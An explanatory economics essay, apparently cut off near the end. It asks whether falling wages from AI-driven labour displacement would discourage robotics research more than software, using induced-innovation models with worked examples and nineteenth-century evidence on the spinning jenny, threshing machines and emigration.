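Suppose a million warehouse workers earn $20 an hour and a robot can do the same work for $15. The robot saves $5 an hour, so the potential market is worth $5 million an hour. An exoskeleton that raises a worker's output by 10% is worth about $2 an hour to an employer, or $2 million an hour across all the workers.

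Now suppose crowding lowers pay to $18 and raises the number of workers to 1.25 million. The robot saves $3 an hour and its potential market shrinks to $3.75 million. The exoskeleton is worth $1.80 an hour and its market grows to $2.25 million. An investor who was undecided between the two projects now has a reason to choose the exoskeleton. At the lower wage, the number of workers would have to rise by 67% to keep the robot's market at its original size, but by only 11% to do the same for the exoskeleton.

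The effect depends on the robot's cost. If the robot cost only $5 an hour, the same pay cut would reduce its saving from $15 to $13 an hour, and with 25% more workers to replace, the value of its potential market would grow by about 8%. Crowding therefore most discourages research on robots that would be only slightly cheaper than people, and it could even encourage research on very cheap robots.

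Crowding does not always enlarge the market for tools that workers use, either. If the number of workers rose by only 5% while pay fell by 10%, the exoskeleton's market would shrink to $1.89 million. In this case the elasticity is below the threshold, so the workers' total wage bill falls.

### Strongly labour-saving technology

The 2002 theory explains which of two groups inventors serve, but not whether cheap labour raises or lowers the total amount of invention. *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (Acemoglu, 2010) addresses that question.

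Write output as *G*(*L*, *Z*, θ), where *L* is labour, *Z* is everything else that firms use and θ is the level of technology. Reaching level θ costs the inventor *C*(θ), and each further step costs more than the last. The inventor chooses the level that maximises *G* − *C*. The marginal product of labour is what one more worker adds to output, or ∂*G*/∂*L*. Acemoglu defines two kinds of technology by how an advance changes it:

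- **Strongly labour-saving:** ∂²*G*/∂*L*∂θ < 0, so an advance lowers the marginal product of labour.
- **Strongly labour-complementary:** ∂²*G*/∂*L*∂θ > 0, so an advance raises it.

The theorem is that scarce labour encourages technological advances if technology is strongly labour-saving, and discourages them if it is strongly labour-complementary. If several technologies advance together, the theorem also requires that progress in one does not make the others less worthwhile.

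The proof rests on a symmetry. The cross-derivative is the same in whichever order one differentiates, so it measures both how technology changes the value of a worker and how a worker changes the value of technology. If a better robot makes an extra worker less useful, then an extra worker makes a better robot less useful by the same amount. With a single technology, the response to labour supply is:

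**dθ/dL = (∂²G/∂L∂θ) ÷ (C″ − ∂²G/∂θ²)**

The denominator is positive because research has rising costs and diminishing benefits, so the sign of the cross-derivative decides the result.

Acemoglu gives a numerical example of strongly labour-saving technology in which θ measures how far firms have shifted tasks from workers to machines. With capital and land both fixed at 1, output and research costs are:

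**G = 3[θ + (1 − θ)L^(1/3)]** and **C = 3θ²/2**

The inventor chooses θ = 1 − *L*^(1/3). When the supply of labour is 1/125, θ is 0.80 and the wage is 5. If the supply almost doubles to 1/64, θ falls to 0.75 and the wage to 4. The wage would have fallen to 3.2 if technology had not changed, so the reduction in automation prevents nearly half of the pay cut. Acemoglu chose these numbers to make the algebra easy, so the example shows that the conjecture is possible but not how large the effect would be.

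For strongly labour-complementary technology, the standard example is the Cobb-Douglas production function, in which technology multiplies a fixed power of labour:

**G = H(Z, θ) × L^β**

An advance that increases *H* by 10% increases both total output and the marginal product of labour by 10%. If β is two-thirds, doubling the workforce makes the same advance worth 59% more. Scheduling software that makes every building site run more smoothly could be such an advance, so cheap and plentiful labour would encourage research on it.

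Robots are more likely to be strongly labour-saving, but not all will be. Acemoglu analyses a model in which machines take over tasks one after another, as they do in Korinek and Suh's. Each takeover leaves workers with fewer tasks but also raises total output. If the gain in output is large and workers receive a large share of income, an advance can raise the marginal product of labour, and so not be strongly labour-saving. If Acemoglu's model also includes a fixed input such as land, so that labour and capital together have diminishing returns, automation is always strongly labour-saving.

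Tools can also be strongly labour-saving. If a building site has only ten cranes, and the cranes limit how much gets built, better tools for the builders mean the site needs fewer of them. In Acemoglu's formula for technology that makes each worker more productive, this happens if the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is below 0.4, assuming labour receives 60% of income, capital receives 40% and there is no fixed input. Crowding could then hurt the exoskeleton in the warehouse just as it hurts the robot.

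Cheaper labour can speed up research in one industry and slow it in another because their technologies differ. Acemoglu proves this for an economy with many sectors. When the labour supply grows, the wage falls and every sector hires more people. Sectors whose technology is strongly labour-saving then do less research, and sectors whose technology is strongly labour-complementary do more. For example, research on warehouse robots could decline while research on surgical instruments increased.

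### Why many growth models contradict Hicks

In most economic growth models, scarce labour slows technological progress. Some of these models assume that new technology arrives inside new equipment. When firms have fewer workers, they have less use for equipment, so they buy less of it and adopt less technology. In other models, inventors earn more when more people can use their inventions, so a smaller workforce reduces the reward for inventing. Depending on the model, this lowers either the growth rate of technology or its long-run level.

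Both kinds of model assume that technology makes an extra worker more valuable, which rules out Hicks's result. The assumption seems reasonable, because wages and technology have risen together for most of modern history. But historians who follow H. J. Habakkuk in crediting scarce labour for American mechanisation need a model with a different kind of technology.

Acemoglu shows that automation can be strongly labour-saving even in an economy where wages keep rising. In this version of the model, each year's automation adds to knowledge that makes everyone more productive in later years. Further automation lowers the marginal product of labour today, but the knowledge gained from earlier automation has already raised it. A larger supply of labour reduces automation in the current year and then slows the growth of both output and wages. If robotics works this way, a period of cheap labour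 could reduce later wages even after the crowding has ended.

There must also be some market failure before scarce labour can produce an advance, which Acemoglu defines as a change that raises output net of the technology's cost. In a perfectly competitive economy with no spillovers, firms that choose their own technology already maximise net output, so a small change caused by scarcer labour cannot raise it. Inventors with market power do too little research, because part of the benefit goes to the firms that use their machines. Scarce labour can then push research closer to the best level, and cheap labour can push it further away.

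The same theorem covers minimum wages. Acemoglu shows that a minimum wage above the market level affects technology in the same way as scarce labour, provided that employers want fewer workers at higher wages once technology has adjusted. Evidence from minimum wages can therefore bear on the conjecture. A minimum wage makes workers more expensive and reduces how many of them firms employ, which is the opposite of what crowding does.

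None of this shows which kind of technology robots are in practice. Acemoglu calls the effect of labour scarcity an open empirical question, whose answer probably varies by period and industry. *The Neoclassical Approach to Induced Technical Change* (Brugger and Gehrke, 2016) traces this theory from Hicks to Acemoglu and concludes that its models are still unsatisfactory in several respects.

### Abundant capital as a cause of automation

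Hicks wrote about relative prices, and labour can become cheaper than it used to be while still becoming more expensive compared with machines. He thought capital had grown faster than labour in Europe for several centuries, and that this had stimulated labour-saving invention.

In the standard theory, more capital always raises wages in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, because each worker has more equipment to use. The proof assumes that technology stays fixed. Acemoglu (2025) argues in *2023 Klein Lecture—Capital and Wages* that if inventors can choose how far to automate, abundant capital makes automation more rewarding, and the extra automation can lower wages by more than the extra equipment raises them.

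In one of Acemoglu's examples, the level of automation depends only on capital per worker, *k*:

**automation = 1 − 1/ln(k)**

Raising capital, *k*, from 4 to 7.4 increases automation from 28% to 50% and lowers the wage from 0.77 to 0.68. Beyond that point, more capital raises the wage again, to 0.82 when *k* is 20 and automation is 67%. More capital lowers wages only if automation responds strongly to it, the direct benefit of extra equipment is small, and automation itself raises productivity only a little.

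Acemoglu also models a growing economy in which inventors can either automate tasks or make workers more productive. In this model, a permanent rise in saving leads to more automation and less progress in making workers more productive. Wages still grow in the long run, but more slowly than without the extra saving.

Abundant capital could therefore keep robotics research going while labour is cheap. The 2010 example shows how. If capital varies as well as labour, the same equations give:

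**θ = K^(1/3) − L^(1/3)**

When the supply of labour rose from 1/125 to 1/64, automation fell from 0.80 to 0.75. A 16% increase in capital would be enough to bring it back to 0.80, even though the wage would then be lower still, at 3.2 instead of 4. In this example, low wages alongside continued robotics research would not show that wages have no effect on research, because extra capital could be offsetting their effect.

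AI profits could supply some of that capital. Suppose an employer borrows $100,000 to buy a robot that works 2,000 hours a year. Before any of the loan is repaid, each percentage point of interest costs $1,000 a year, or 50 cents an hour. If plentiful savings lowered the interest rate from 10% to 6%, the robot would cost $2 an hour less to use, which would offset a fall in hourly pay from $20 to $18. Inventors would also find it cheaper to wait years for a return on their research.

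Profits could also help more directly. Robotics research is hard to finance with loans because a lender can't repossess much if a project fails. A company that earns a lot from AI software can pay for the research itself, and might do so even for a modest return, as long as that return was better than its other options.

But those options include building more data centres, buying other companies and returning money to shareholders. If data centres offer the best return, they could absorb so much capital that interest rates rise and robots become more expensive to finance. Acemoglu lists firms' retained earnings as a possible source of capital, and names AI and robotics as areas where the theory needs more work. The lecture does not estimate how automation research responds when capital becomes more abundant. Without that estimate, the theory cannot show whether AI profits would offset the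 effect of cheap labour or simply pay for more AI.

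## Why a wage fall may weaken robotics more than software

Pay for office work should fall before pay for physical work, so the conjecture has to explain why low pay would hold back robotics more than software. In a well-known economic account, automation can limit itself by making labour cheaper, but the basic version treats all workers alike. Explaining the difference also requires comparing the costs of robots and software.

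### The self-correcting loop

In *The Race between Man and Machine*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) rank tasks by the size of people's advantage over machines. Machines do every task below a threshold, and people do the rest. The range of tasks stays the same length because each new task at the top replaces an old one at the bottom. Researchers can automate another task, which moves the threshold up, or create a new task, which gives people more to do. Newspaper layout software is an example of automation, while web design was a new task when companies first hired people to do it.

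A simplified version shows how automation makes labour cheaper relative to machines. Suppose customers spend the same amount on every task and machines do a share *a* of the tasks. Capital owners then receive a share *a* of income and workers receive the rest, so:

**wage ÷ cost of capital = ((1 − a) ÷ a) × (K ÷ L)**

Here *K* is the number of machines and *L* is the number of workers. With ten machines per worker and machines doing 40% of tasks, an hour of labour costs as much as 15 machine-hours. If researchers automate more tasks, so that machines do 50%, an hour of labour costs as much as 10 machine-hours. Pay may still have risen in dollars, because automation raises total output, but it has fallen relative to the cost of capital.

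Suppose that in another task one worker produces as much as 12 machines. Before the extra automation, machines could do the task for 20% less than the worker. Afterwards they would cost 20% more than the worker, so an inventor would earn nothing by automating it.

Cheaper labour also makes it more profitable to create new tasks for people. Research therefore shifts from automation towards new tasks, people's share of the work recovers, and labour becomes expensive again. In the example, if new tasks brought the machines' share back to 40%, the ratio would return to its original 15 and automation would be profitable again. Acemoglu and Restrepo prove that an economy can settle into stable growth with both kinds of research advancing together.

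Saving partly counteracts this loop. Automation raises the return on capital, so people save more and build more machines. With 15 machines per worker, the ratio would return to 15 without any new tasks. Each further step of automation is still harder to justify, because the remaining tasks are the ones where people have the greatest advantage.

### Where the loop breaks

The loop fails when the long-run cost of capital is low enough relative to the wage. Acemoglu and Restrepo find that machines then end up doing everything. Even the tasks at which people have the greatest advantage are cheaper to automate, so a fall in pay no longer protects any task from automation.

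The balancing force also depends on people being better than machines at new tasks. If AI can do a new task as soon as somebody thinks of it, creating more of them does not raise wages. Researchers must also be able to switch from automating tasks to creating them. If automating becomes permanently easier than creating tasks, the economy settles with machines doing a larger share of the work. In a research brief on the same model, Acemoglu and Restrepo call the balancing force powerful but say there is "no guarantee" that it is powerful enough.

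There is little evidence that inventors switch in this way. According to AlphaGalileo's summary of the patent study by Hémous, Olsen and colleagues, inventions unrelated to automation, such as improvements in energy efficiency, do not respond to wage shocks. This is only weak evidence against the loop, because energy efficiency is a poor measure of new tasks for people. *Directed Technical Change in Labor and Environmental Economics* (Hémous and Olsen, 2021) connects growing inequality with the lack of a balanced growth path, which would fit a loop that works slowly or not at all.

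Even where the loop holds, it doesn't support the conjecture about robots, because the basic model has only one wage and one kind of machine. If software takes over office tasks and labour becomes cheaper, every kind of automation becomes less attractive, including further software automation.

### Rising wages as a cause of automation

In *The Rise of the Machines*, Hémous and Olsen (2022) distinguish low-skill from high-skill workers. In their model, automation replaces low-skill workers, while the invention of new products raises demand for labour. As the economy grows, low-skill wages rise, and a growing share of innovation goes into automation. The skill premium then rises and the labour share falls. When fitted to the United States, the model reproduces the paths of the skill premium, the labour share and labour productivity.

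In an earlier draft, Hémous and Olsen write that while low-skill wages are low, there is little automation, and inequality and the labour share stay constant. Once wages have risen enough, investment in automation increases, which they say slows the later growth of low-skill wages and may even make them fall.

In both models, expensive labour encourages automation, as the conjecture requires. Acemoglu and Restrepo ask why automation might stop short of taking over all work, while Hémous and Olsen ask why it became so important. In Hémous and Olsen's model, crowding that pushed down pay for less educated workers would move an economy back towards the period when few people bothered to automate.

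The model can also produce falling wages alongside a lot of automation research, if the automation causes the fall. A fall in warehouse pay caused by warehouse robots would therefore be a sign that robotics was succeeding, but the conjecture concerns a fall caused by something outside the warehouse. Because automation in the model replaces only low-skill workers, the model cannot show what happens to software that replaces accountants when accountants' wages fall.

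### How sensitive the saving is to the wage

The cost of the machine can explain why software and robots might respond differently. If the machine cost *c* stays the same, a $1 fall in the wage *w* reduces the saving per hour, *w* − *c*, by $1. To turn this into an elasticity, multiply the change in the saving per dollar of wage, which is 1, by the wage and divide by the saving:

**elasticity of the saving = w ÷ (w − c)**

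The elasticity is close to 1 when the machine costs almost nothing, and it grows without limit as the machine cost approaches the wage. A robot that costs $15 an hour and replaces a worker paid $20 an hour has an elasticity of 20 ÷ (20 − 15), or 4. Software that costs $1 an hour and replaces a worker paid $40 an hour has an elasticity of 40 ÷ (40 − 1), or about 1.03. The table shows the effect of a 20% wage fall on both, and on a much cheaper robot and a much more expensive program.

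| Machine | Wage | Machine cost | Saving | Elasticity | Saving after a 20% wage fall | Change in saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | $40 | $1 | $39 | 1.03 | $31 | −21% |
| Expensive software | $40 | $30 | $10 | 4.00 | $2 | −80% |
| Cheap robot | $20 | $5 | $15 | 1.33 | $11 | −27% |
| Robot | $20 | $15 | $5 | 4.00 | $1 | −80% |

Software can keep most of its cost advantage even if office pay falls sooner and further than pay for physical work. The $1 program would lose 80% of its saving, as the $15 robot does, only if office pay fell by 78%, to $8.80 an hour.

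The robot's elasticity also rises as wages fall, while the program's barely changes. At $16 an hour the robot's elasticity is 16, so a further 1% fall in the wage removes 16% of the remaining saving.

The elasticity and the percentage change in the saving depend only on the ratio of machine cost to wage, so a program that needs a lot of computing power for each task can be as close to its break-even wage as a robot. The argument therefore applies to robotics only while robots cost nearly as much as the people they replace. Agility's planning figures for its Digit robot, about $13 an hour against $30.50 for a worker, imply an elasticity of only 1.7, so a 20% wage fall would remove about 35% of the saving. If the robot works only one shift, it costs more than the worker, so there is no saving.

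The formula also assumes that a fall in wages doesn't change the cost of using robots. If the technicians who install and repair robots were paid less too, the saving would fall by less.

### From the saving to the inventor's reward

A robot's price includes its maker's profit, so the customer's saving is only part of what the robot is worth. Suppose the robot that rents for $15 an hour costs its maker $12 an hour to build and maintain. When the wage falls from $20 to $16, the customer's saving falls by 80%, from $5 an hour to $1, but the combined gain to customer and maker falls by half, from $8 to $4. The maker can also keep selling by accepting a lower price. Calculations that use a robot's price as its cost therefore exaggerate how much a wage fall hurts robotics as a whole.

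An investor in a robot that will go on sale in ten years also considers what the robot will cost then. If research is likely to bring that cost down to $5, a 20% wage fall removes only 27% of the saving.

So far the calculation has measured the value of having a machine at all, but research can also improve a machine that people already use. If research cuts the robot's cost from $15 to $10 an hour, users gain $5 for every hour it runs, whether the workers it replaces would have earned $20 or $16. Lower wages reduce the reward for this research only by reducing the hours that robots run.

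That reduction can still be large. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, a firm with very many competitors automates a share of its tasks equal to *s*/*k*, where *s* is the saving per task and *k* measures integration costs. Its total gain after paying for integration is *s*²/2*k*. If the robot's saving falls from $5 to $1, the firm uses robots for 80% fewer tasks, so a small improvement in the robots is worth 80% less. The total gain falls by 96%, because the firm automates far fewer tasks and saves far less on each.

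This effect may not apply to software. If *k* is $20, software saves enough for the firm to automate every task both before the wage fall, when the saving is $39, and after it, when the saving is $31. A small cut in the cost of running the software is therefore worth the same before and after. However, the model assumes that every firm has a fixed number of tasks, and it leaves out the extra physical work for robots that arriving displaced workers could create.

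### Less sensitive does not mean faster

A wage fall that weakens robotics more than software does not necessarily speed up software development. In the example, the saving from software still falls by about a fifth, which if anything gives developers less reason to invest. Software progress would accelerate only if money or staff moved there from robotics.

Suppose investors spend $100 million on software research and $10 million on robotics, and cut each budget in proportion to the fall in its saving. Software research falls to about $79 million and robotics to $2 million. Software's share of the total rises from 91% to 98%, but it receives a fifth less money. Falling wages could accelerate software research only if investors instead keep the total at $110 million and divide it in these new proportions, which would give software about $107 million, 7% more than before.

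In practice, research budgets depend on many things besides wages, and researchers can't always change fields. An expert in training neural networks could move from a robotics company to a software company within weeks, but a gearbox specialist probably couldn't, and would add little to the development of a language model.

### When competitors automate too much

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas test the self-correcting loop in a setting where firms compete for customers. When a firm automates, its displaced workers spend less, and every firm in the industry loses sales. The automating firm keeps all of its cost savings but bears only its share of the lost sales, which is a tenth if there are ten equal firms. Each firm therefore automates more than the firms would choose if they decided together, and both workers and owners end up worse off.

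Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that falling wages only partly correct this, because a firm with ten equal competitors bears the same share of the lost sales at any wage.

Their illustrative numbers show how partial it is. The wage is $1, the machine cost is 30 cents, and each displaced worker's lost spending costs the industry 35% of the wage. With very many competitors, firms automate twice as much as would be best for them jointly. If the wage then falls to 80 cents while the machine cost stays the same, automation falls by 29% but the excess falls by only 20%, so more than half of the remaining automation is excessive.

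The same model gives a further reason to expect different results for robots and software. No firm automates unless the number of firms in the industry exceeds a threshold, which with these spending assumptions is:

**threshold = 0.35 × w ÷ (w − c)**

An industry automates only if its number of firms exceeds a threshold, which equals the elasticity of the saving multiplied by 0.35. For the $15 robot, the threshold is 1.4 at a wage of $20, so any industry with at least two firms adopts some robots. At a wage of $16, the threshold rises to 5.6, so industries with five or fewer firms adopt none. For the $1 program, the threshold is about 0.36 at both the original and the lower office wage, so even a monopolist automates.

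The size of the effect depends on the assumption that workers spend half their income on the products of the firms that employ them. This assumption fits a whole economy better than a single industry, since warehouse workers, for example, spend little of their pay on warehousing. If workers spent only 5% of their income this way, the robot's threshold would stay below 1 even at the lower wage, and no industry would give up robots because of this effect.

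Competition may also keep firms interested in software for reasons that have little to do with pay. If AI produces more per task than a worker does, a firm that automates faster than its rivals can take some of their customers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this a Red Queen effect. Every firm automates to gain market share, but none gains any because the others do the same. The motive depends on the industry's total sales and would remain if automation saved less per hour of work. A robot that works more slowly than a person doesn't give a firm this advantage.

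The model describes adoption and holds machine costs fixed. The paper suggests that firms in such a race might also put too much of their research into AI that replaces workers, but it does not model that research. It also notes that the loop could stop automation completely, but only if wages fell almost to the cost of the machine. Workers would then keep their jobs but earn little more than the machines cost.

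### Workers who train their replacements

New tasks protect workers only until machines can do them. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model an economy in which doing a task produces data, and the data improve the machines that could take it over. For each task:

**machine productivity = f × D^η**

*D* is the amount of data, *f* measures how useful data are for the task, and η, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly the benefit of extra data diminishes. People have the advantage at first because they learn from few examples, but machines catch up as data accumulate.

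This undermines the second half of Acemoglu and Restrepo's loop. People may be better than machines at a new task when it first appears, but doing it produces the data later used to automate it. Farboodi and colleagues suggest that if new tasks appear slowly, data from similar older tasks may be enough to automate them quickly, without data from people doing the new tasks.

In the main model, where data from one task do not help with another, the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily customers can replace one task's output with another's. If it is at most 1/η, machines eventually do almost everything and wages stop growing. If it is higher and data are much more useful for some tasks than for others, machines concentrate on a few tasks with plentiful data, and wages keep growing. When substitution is hard, people's output is in greater demand, which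 helps wages for a while but also produces more of the data that machines lack.

Full automation can take a long time. With a fixed amount of capital, the share of tasks left to people eventually shrinks in proportion to time raised to the power −η/(1 − η). If η is 0.2, as in many of the simulations, the power is −1/4, so halving the share takes another 15 times the time already elapsed.

In this model, machines improve without anyone deciding to fund research, which is its most important feature for the conjecture. A warehouse that keeps its workers because their wages are low still produces records of how people pick and pack. Low wages would therefore delay the adoption of robots, but data that could improve them would continue to accumulate.

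However, the benefit from crowding would be small. If displaced office workers raised physical output enough to produce 25% more data in total, and η were 0.2, machine productivity would rise by less than 5%. That would cut the robot's cost from $15 to about $14.35 an hour, but a 20% wage fall lowers the break-even target by $4. The data would help more at a higher η, but nobody has established the right value for physical work.

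The data also have to be in a form that machines can use, and most warehouses and building sites don't record workers' movements in enough detail to train a robot. Farboodi and colleagues acknowledge that companies often have to pay people to produce training data separately, though they expect this to become less necessary. Where companies still have to do this, low wages would help robotics. If a robot maker needs 100,000 hours of demonstrations, a fall in pay from $20 to $16 an hour saves it $400,000.

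### Software as a competitor for capital

Software could delay the use of robots even if wages did not fall. Farboodi and colleagues divide the economy into a core of tasks with plentiful data, such as coding, and a periphery where data are scarce. Work in the core produces data that improve the machines there. Capital goes where it earns the most, so machines in the periphery have to become more productive before anyone will use them. This takes longer if data from the core are of little use in the periphery.

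The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, determines whether higher machine productivity in the core raises or lowers this requirement. In Farboodi and colleagues' formula, the machine productivity needed in the periphery is proportional to the core's machine productivity raised to the power (σ − 1)/σ. If σ is 1.5, doubling the core's productivity raises the requirement by 26%. If σ is 0.6, the value that Kording and Marinescu use for physical and intelligence output, doubling it lowers the requirement by 37%. In that case, customers want more physical output to go with the cheap software, which makes physical workers expensive and machines that replace them more attractive.

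The formula also holds total capital fixed. When σ is 1.5, doubling the capital stock lowers the requirement by 37%, which more than offsets a doubling of productivity in the core. Better software would therefore hold back robots in this model only if customers readily accepted digital substitutes for physical work and investment did not keep up.

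## Labour scarcity and machinery in the nineteenth century

Engineers from Britain who toured American workshops in the 1850s reported that machines did work that British craftsmen still did by hand. Historians have argued ever since about whether high American wages were the reason. More recent studies compare places within one country that lost different numbers of workers to war, emigration or disease.

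### Habakkuk's thesis

The British economic historian H. J. Habakkuk gave the best-known explanation in *American and British Technology in the Nineteenth Century* (1962). Land in America was cheap and plentiful, so factory owners had to match the good living that workers could earn by farming. Acemoglu quotes Habakkuk on "the dearness and inelasticity of American, compared with British, labour". Labour was dear because each worker cost more, and inelastic because an employer who wanted many more workers had to raise pay steeply to get them. A growing British firm could hire at the going wage, but a growing American firm had to offer higher wages, which gave it an extra reason to buy machines. Crowding would reduce both the dearness and the inelasticity of labour, because it lowers pay and makes hiring easy.

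Critics raised three main objections. The American economist Peter Temin pointed out in 1966 that capital was expensive in America too. Suppose American wages were 50% higher than British wages, but interest and wear on a machine cost 15% of its price each year in America and 10% in Britain. If the machine's price was the same in both countries, it would also cost 50% more to use in America, and American employers would have no extra reason to mechanise. But a manufacturer who uses the same methods as a foreign rival and sells at the same price cannot pay more for both labour and capital, so American firms must have had some advantage, such as better methods or cheaper materials.

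Paul David, another economic historian, emphasised natural resources in *Technical Choice, Innovation and Economic Growth* (1975). Many American machines used large amounts of wood and water power. A fast saw that wastes timber is worth buying where timber is cheap, even if the sawyer it replaces earns little. On this view, cheap resources encouraged mechanisation directly, and their abundance also partly explained high wages.

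John James and Jonathan Skinner (1985) analysed industries that relied on skilled craftsmen separately from those that did not, and concluded that American manufacturers used machinery and materials mainly to save skilled labour. If they are right, the American example is less relevant to warehouse robots, because displaced office workers would mostly enter physical jobs that take little training and would affect the pay of skilled machinists much less.

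### Allen and the spinning jenny

The economic historian Robert Allen makes a similar argument about eighteenth-century Britain in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective*. In his view, Britain had unusually high wages and cheap energy, and its famous inventions used more coal and capital in order to use less labour. Cheap coal mattered for steam engines and iron furnaces, but women turned the spinning jenny by hand, so the jenny is a fairly pure test of the effect of wages.

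A spinning wheel makes one thread at a time. James Hargreaves, a Lancashire weaver, built a machine in the 1760s that turned a whole row of spindles from one wheel, and a model with 24 spindles soon became standard. It cost about 70 shillings, while a spinning wheel cost about one. Allen (2007), in *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature*, calculates the return that a woman spinning at home would earn by buying one:

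**J = sum over t = 1 to n of (w × ΔL − m) ÷ (1 + r)^t**

**ΔL = Y × D × (1 − 1/P)**

*J* is the price of the jenny, *w* is a full day's pay for spinning, *m* is yearly maintenance, *n* is the jenny's life in years and *r* is the rate of return. ΔL, the number of days of work saved each year, depends on the days worked per year (*Y*), the fraction of each day spent spinning (*D*) and how many times more yarn a woman makes per hour with a jenny than with a wheel (*P*).

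In the central case, a woman spins for 40% of the day on 250 days a year, and the jenny triples her output per hour, so it saves her about 67 full days of work a year. Allen assumes the jenny lasts ten years and maintenance costs a tenth of its price each year. The last row of the table, calculated with the same formula, gives the daily wage at which the jenny would return 15%, roughly what other investments paid.

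| | England | France |
|---|---|---|
| Full day's pay for spinning | 6.25 pence | 9 sous |
| Price of a jenny | 840 pence | 2,800 sous |
| Days of pay needed to buy one | 134 | 311 |
| Value of labour saved per year | 417 pence | 600 sous |
| Maintenance per year | 84 pence | 280 sous |
| Annual return | 38% | 2.5% |
| Daily pay needed for a 15% return | 3.8 pence | 12.6 sous |

Allen estimates a return of −5.2% for India, based on a guessed price for the jenny. Under other assumptions about hours and output, the English return ranges from 12% to 59%, while the French return reaches 15% in only one case. Adoption fits this pattern. Britain had about 20,000 jennies in 1788, while France had about 900 in 1790, even though the French government had obtained a jenny in 1771 and promoted it. Nearly all of the French jennies were in factories with state aid.

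Allen then uses the pattern of adoption to explain where the spinning jenny was invented. Hargreaves spent about three years perfecting it with the support of a local cloth merchant, and Allen puts the total development cost at no more than £500. Nobody in France would have had a reason to spend that, because the machine would not have sold there. Market size also mattered. The Dutch Republic had high wages too, but it had no cotton industry, so an inventor there would have had few customers.

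This last step is an inference, because Allen's calculation measures the reward for using a jenny, not for inventing one. Hargreaves failed to enforce his patent, and mobs destroyed his machines. Inventors and their backers may still have expected a profit, but there is no record of them comparing English and French wages.

### The dispute over spinners' pay

In *Spinning the Industrial Revolution* (2019), Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider challenged the wage figures with evidence on the pay and output of hand spinners from the late sixteenth to the early nineteenth century. They found that spinning was badly paid and that pay did not rise much before the jenny and Arkwright's water frame appeared. If spinners were poorly paid, saving their labour cannot have been a strong reason to invent machines.

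Allen defended the high-wage explanation in a reply, *Spinning Their Wheels* (2020), and Humphries and Schneider rejected that defence in a rejoinder. The dispute depends largely on whether spinners earned little because their pay was low or because they worked short hours. In the 2007 paper, Allen notes that spinners earned between two and five shillings a week, a range he attributes to part-time work. An eighteenth-century observer wrote that a healthy woman without a family could spin a pound of yarn a day, while a woman with a family could spin only two and a half pounds a week. Allen's typical spinner works 40% of a day at a rate of 6.25 pence a day, and so earns only 2.5 pence. Records of women earning that little are therefore compatible with his calculation if the women worked short hours.

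If 2.5 pence was the pay for a full day, however, the jenny would have lost money. The table's last row shows that the jenny would still have returned about 15% if the true English wage had been almost 40% below Allen's figure.

The French result is less secure. Allen's formula assumes that a woman who buys a jenny makes the same amount of yarn as before in less time. *Spinning Jenny and the Industrial Revolution* (Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese, 2011) reworks the equation under alternative assumptions. One is that she works the same hours and sells three times as much yarn. With Allen's other figures, and if the price paid for spinning does not fall, the French return rises from 2.5% to about 54%. In that case, French spinners would have had good reason to buy jennies at French wages, and something else would have to explain why they did not.

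Even accurate wage figures would not settle whether high wages explain Britain's lead. Joel Mokyr, an economic historian, attributes that lead to Britain's culture of inquiry and its many skilled mechanics. Caprettini, in *Where have all the workers gone?*, points out that only one country industrialised first, so comparing Britain with its neighbours can hardly show which explanation is right. Comparing thousands of places within one country is more informative.

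### Threshing machines and the wars with France

Britain fought France almost continuously from 1793 to 1815. At the peak, in 1813, its army and navy had about 350,000 men, or 10% to 14% of the adult male workforce. *Fighting for Growth* (Voth, Caprettini and Trew, 2022) uses this loss of workers to test whether scarce labour led farmers to adopt machinery.

Threshing, which separates grain from straw, took up about half the work on English farms from November to March. A machine did it roughly five times as fast. The Scottish engineer Andrew Meikle invented the threshing machine in the late eighteenth century, but at first farmers used it mainly in northern England, where wages were higher. It spread south during the wars with France. In Dorset, the main reason was a shortage of labourers, which was worst near the sea, according to an official survey of the county in 1812.

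Voth and colleagues divided England and Wales into about 2,600 equal areas. They traced the birthplaces of some 15,000 soldiers and more than 30,000 sailors, and found 4,875 machines in newspaper advertisements for farm sales and in government surveys. Seven types of machine, such as threshers and reapers, replaced manual work. Three others, such as turnip cutters, created work by preparing animal feed that farmers had not previously prepared.

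Areas that lost more men to recruitment adopted more labour-saving machines. Before adjusting for other differences between areas, those with recruitment one standard deviation higher (a measure of how much areas typically differ) had 0.2 standard deviations more of these machines. After those adjustments, Voth and colleagues found no clear relationship between overall recruitment and machines that created work. This makes a general farming boom a less likely explanation, because it should have increased purchases of both kinds.

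Recruiters might still have favoured places that differed in other ways, so the study also uses distance from deep water. Large warships had to anchor in about 15 metres of water and send small boats ashore to seize men. Among areas near the coast, those closer to deep water lost more sailors, but they were no closer to the main commercial ports and supplied no more soldiers. In Norfolk, for example, Smithdon was 2.4 km from deep water and Clackclose was 39 km away. The two districts were otherwise similar, but the navy recruited only in Smithdon, which had 14 labour-saving machines, compared with seven in Clackclose.

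Voth and colleagues estimate, using only the differences in recruitment that come from sea depth, that one standard deviation more naval recruitment led to 0.57 to 0.92 standard deviations more labour-saving machines. These estimates are several times larger than the simple correlation. They attribute most of the gap to poor records, since they have crew lists for only about a third of the ships and a usable birthplace for about a third of the men. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size.

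The study measures the adoption of machines, and it measures labour scarcity by the number of missing men rather than by higher pay. Scarcity may have led farmers to adopt machines by some route other than higher wages. In 1832, a respondent from Burnham in Buckinghamshire told a government commission that threshing machines had considerably reduced the number of workers farmers employed but had not changed wages at all. A farmer who cannot hire anyone to thresh, whatever he offers, will buy a machine even if the official wage has not risen. The conjecture about robots, by contrast, depends on wages falling.

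Two further results connect adoption to invention. Labour shortages led to more machines where at least two young men had trained locally as mechanics, for example wheelwrights or watchmakers. At the Royal Agricultural Society's competitions between 1841 and 1872, threshing machines performed better if they came from counties that had adopted more of them during and after the wars. Local makers had probably learned by building, repairing and adjusting the machines. If robots improve in the same way, employers who delay buying them because labour is cheap would also slow that improvement.

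### Emigration and patents in Sweden

*Mass Migration and Technological Change* (Andersson, Karadja and Prawitz, 2022) studies invention directly by comparing emigration with patents in nearly 2,400 Swedish municipalities. Almost 1.3 million Swedes emigrated between 1860 and 1913, mostly to the United States, and many of the early emigrants were farm labourers.

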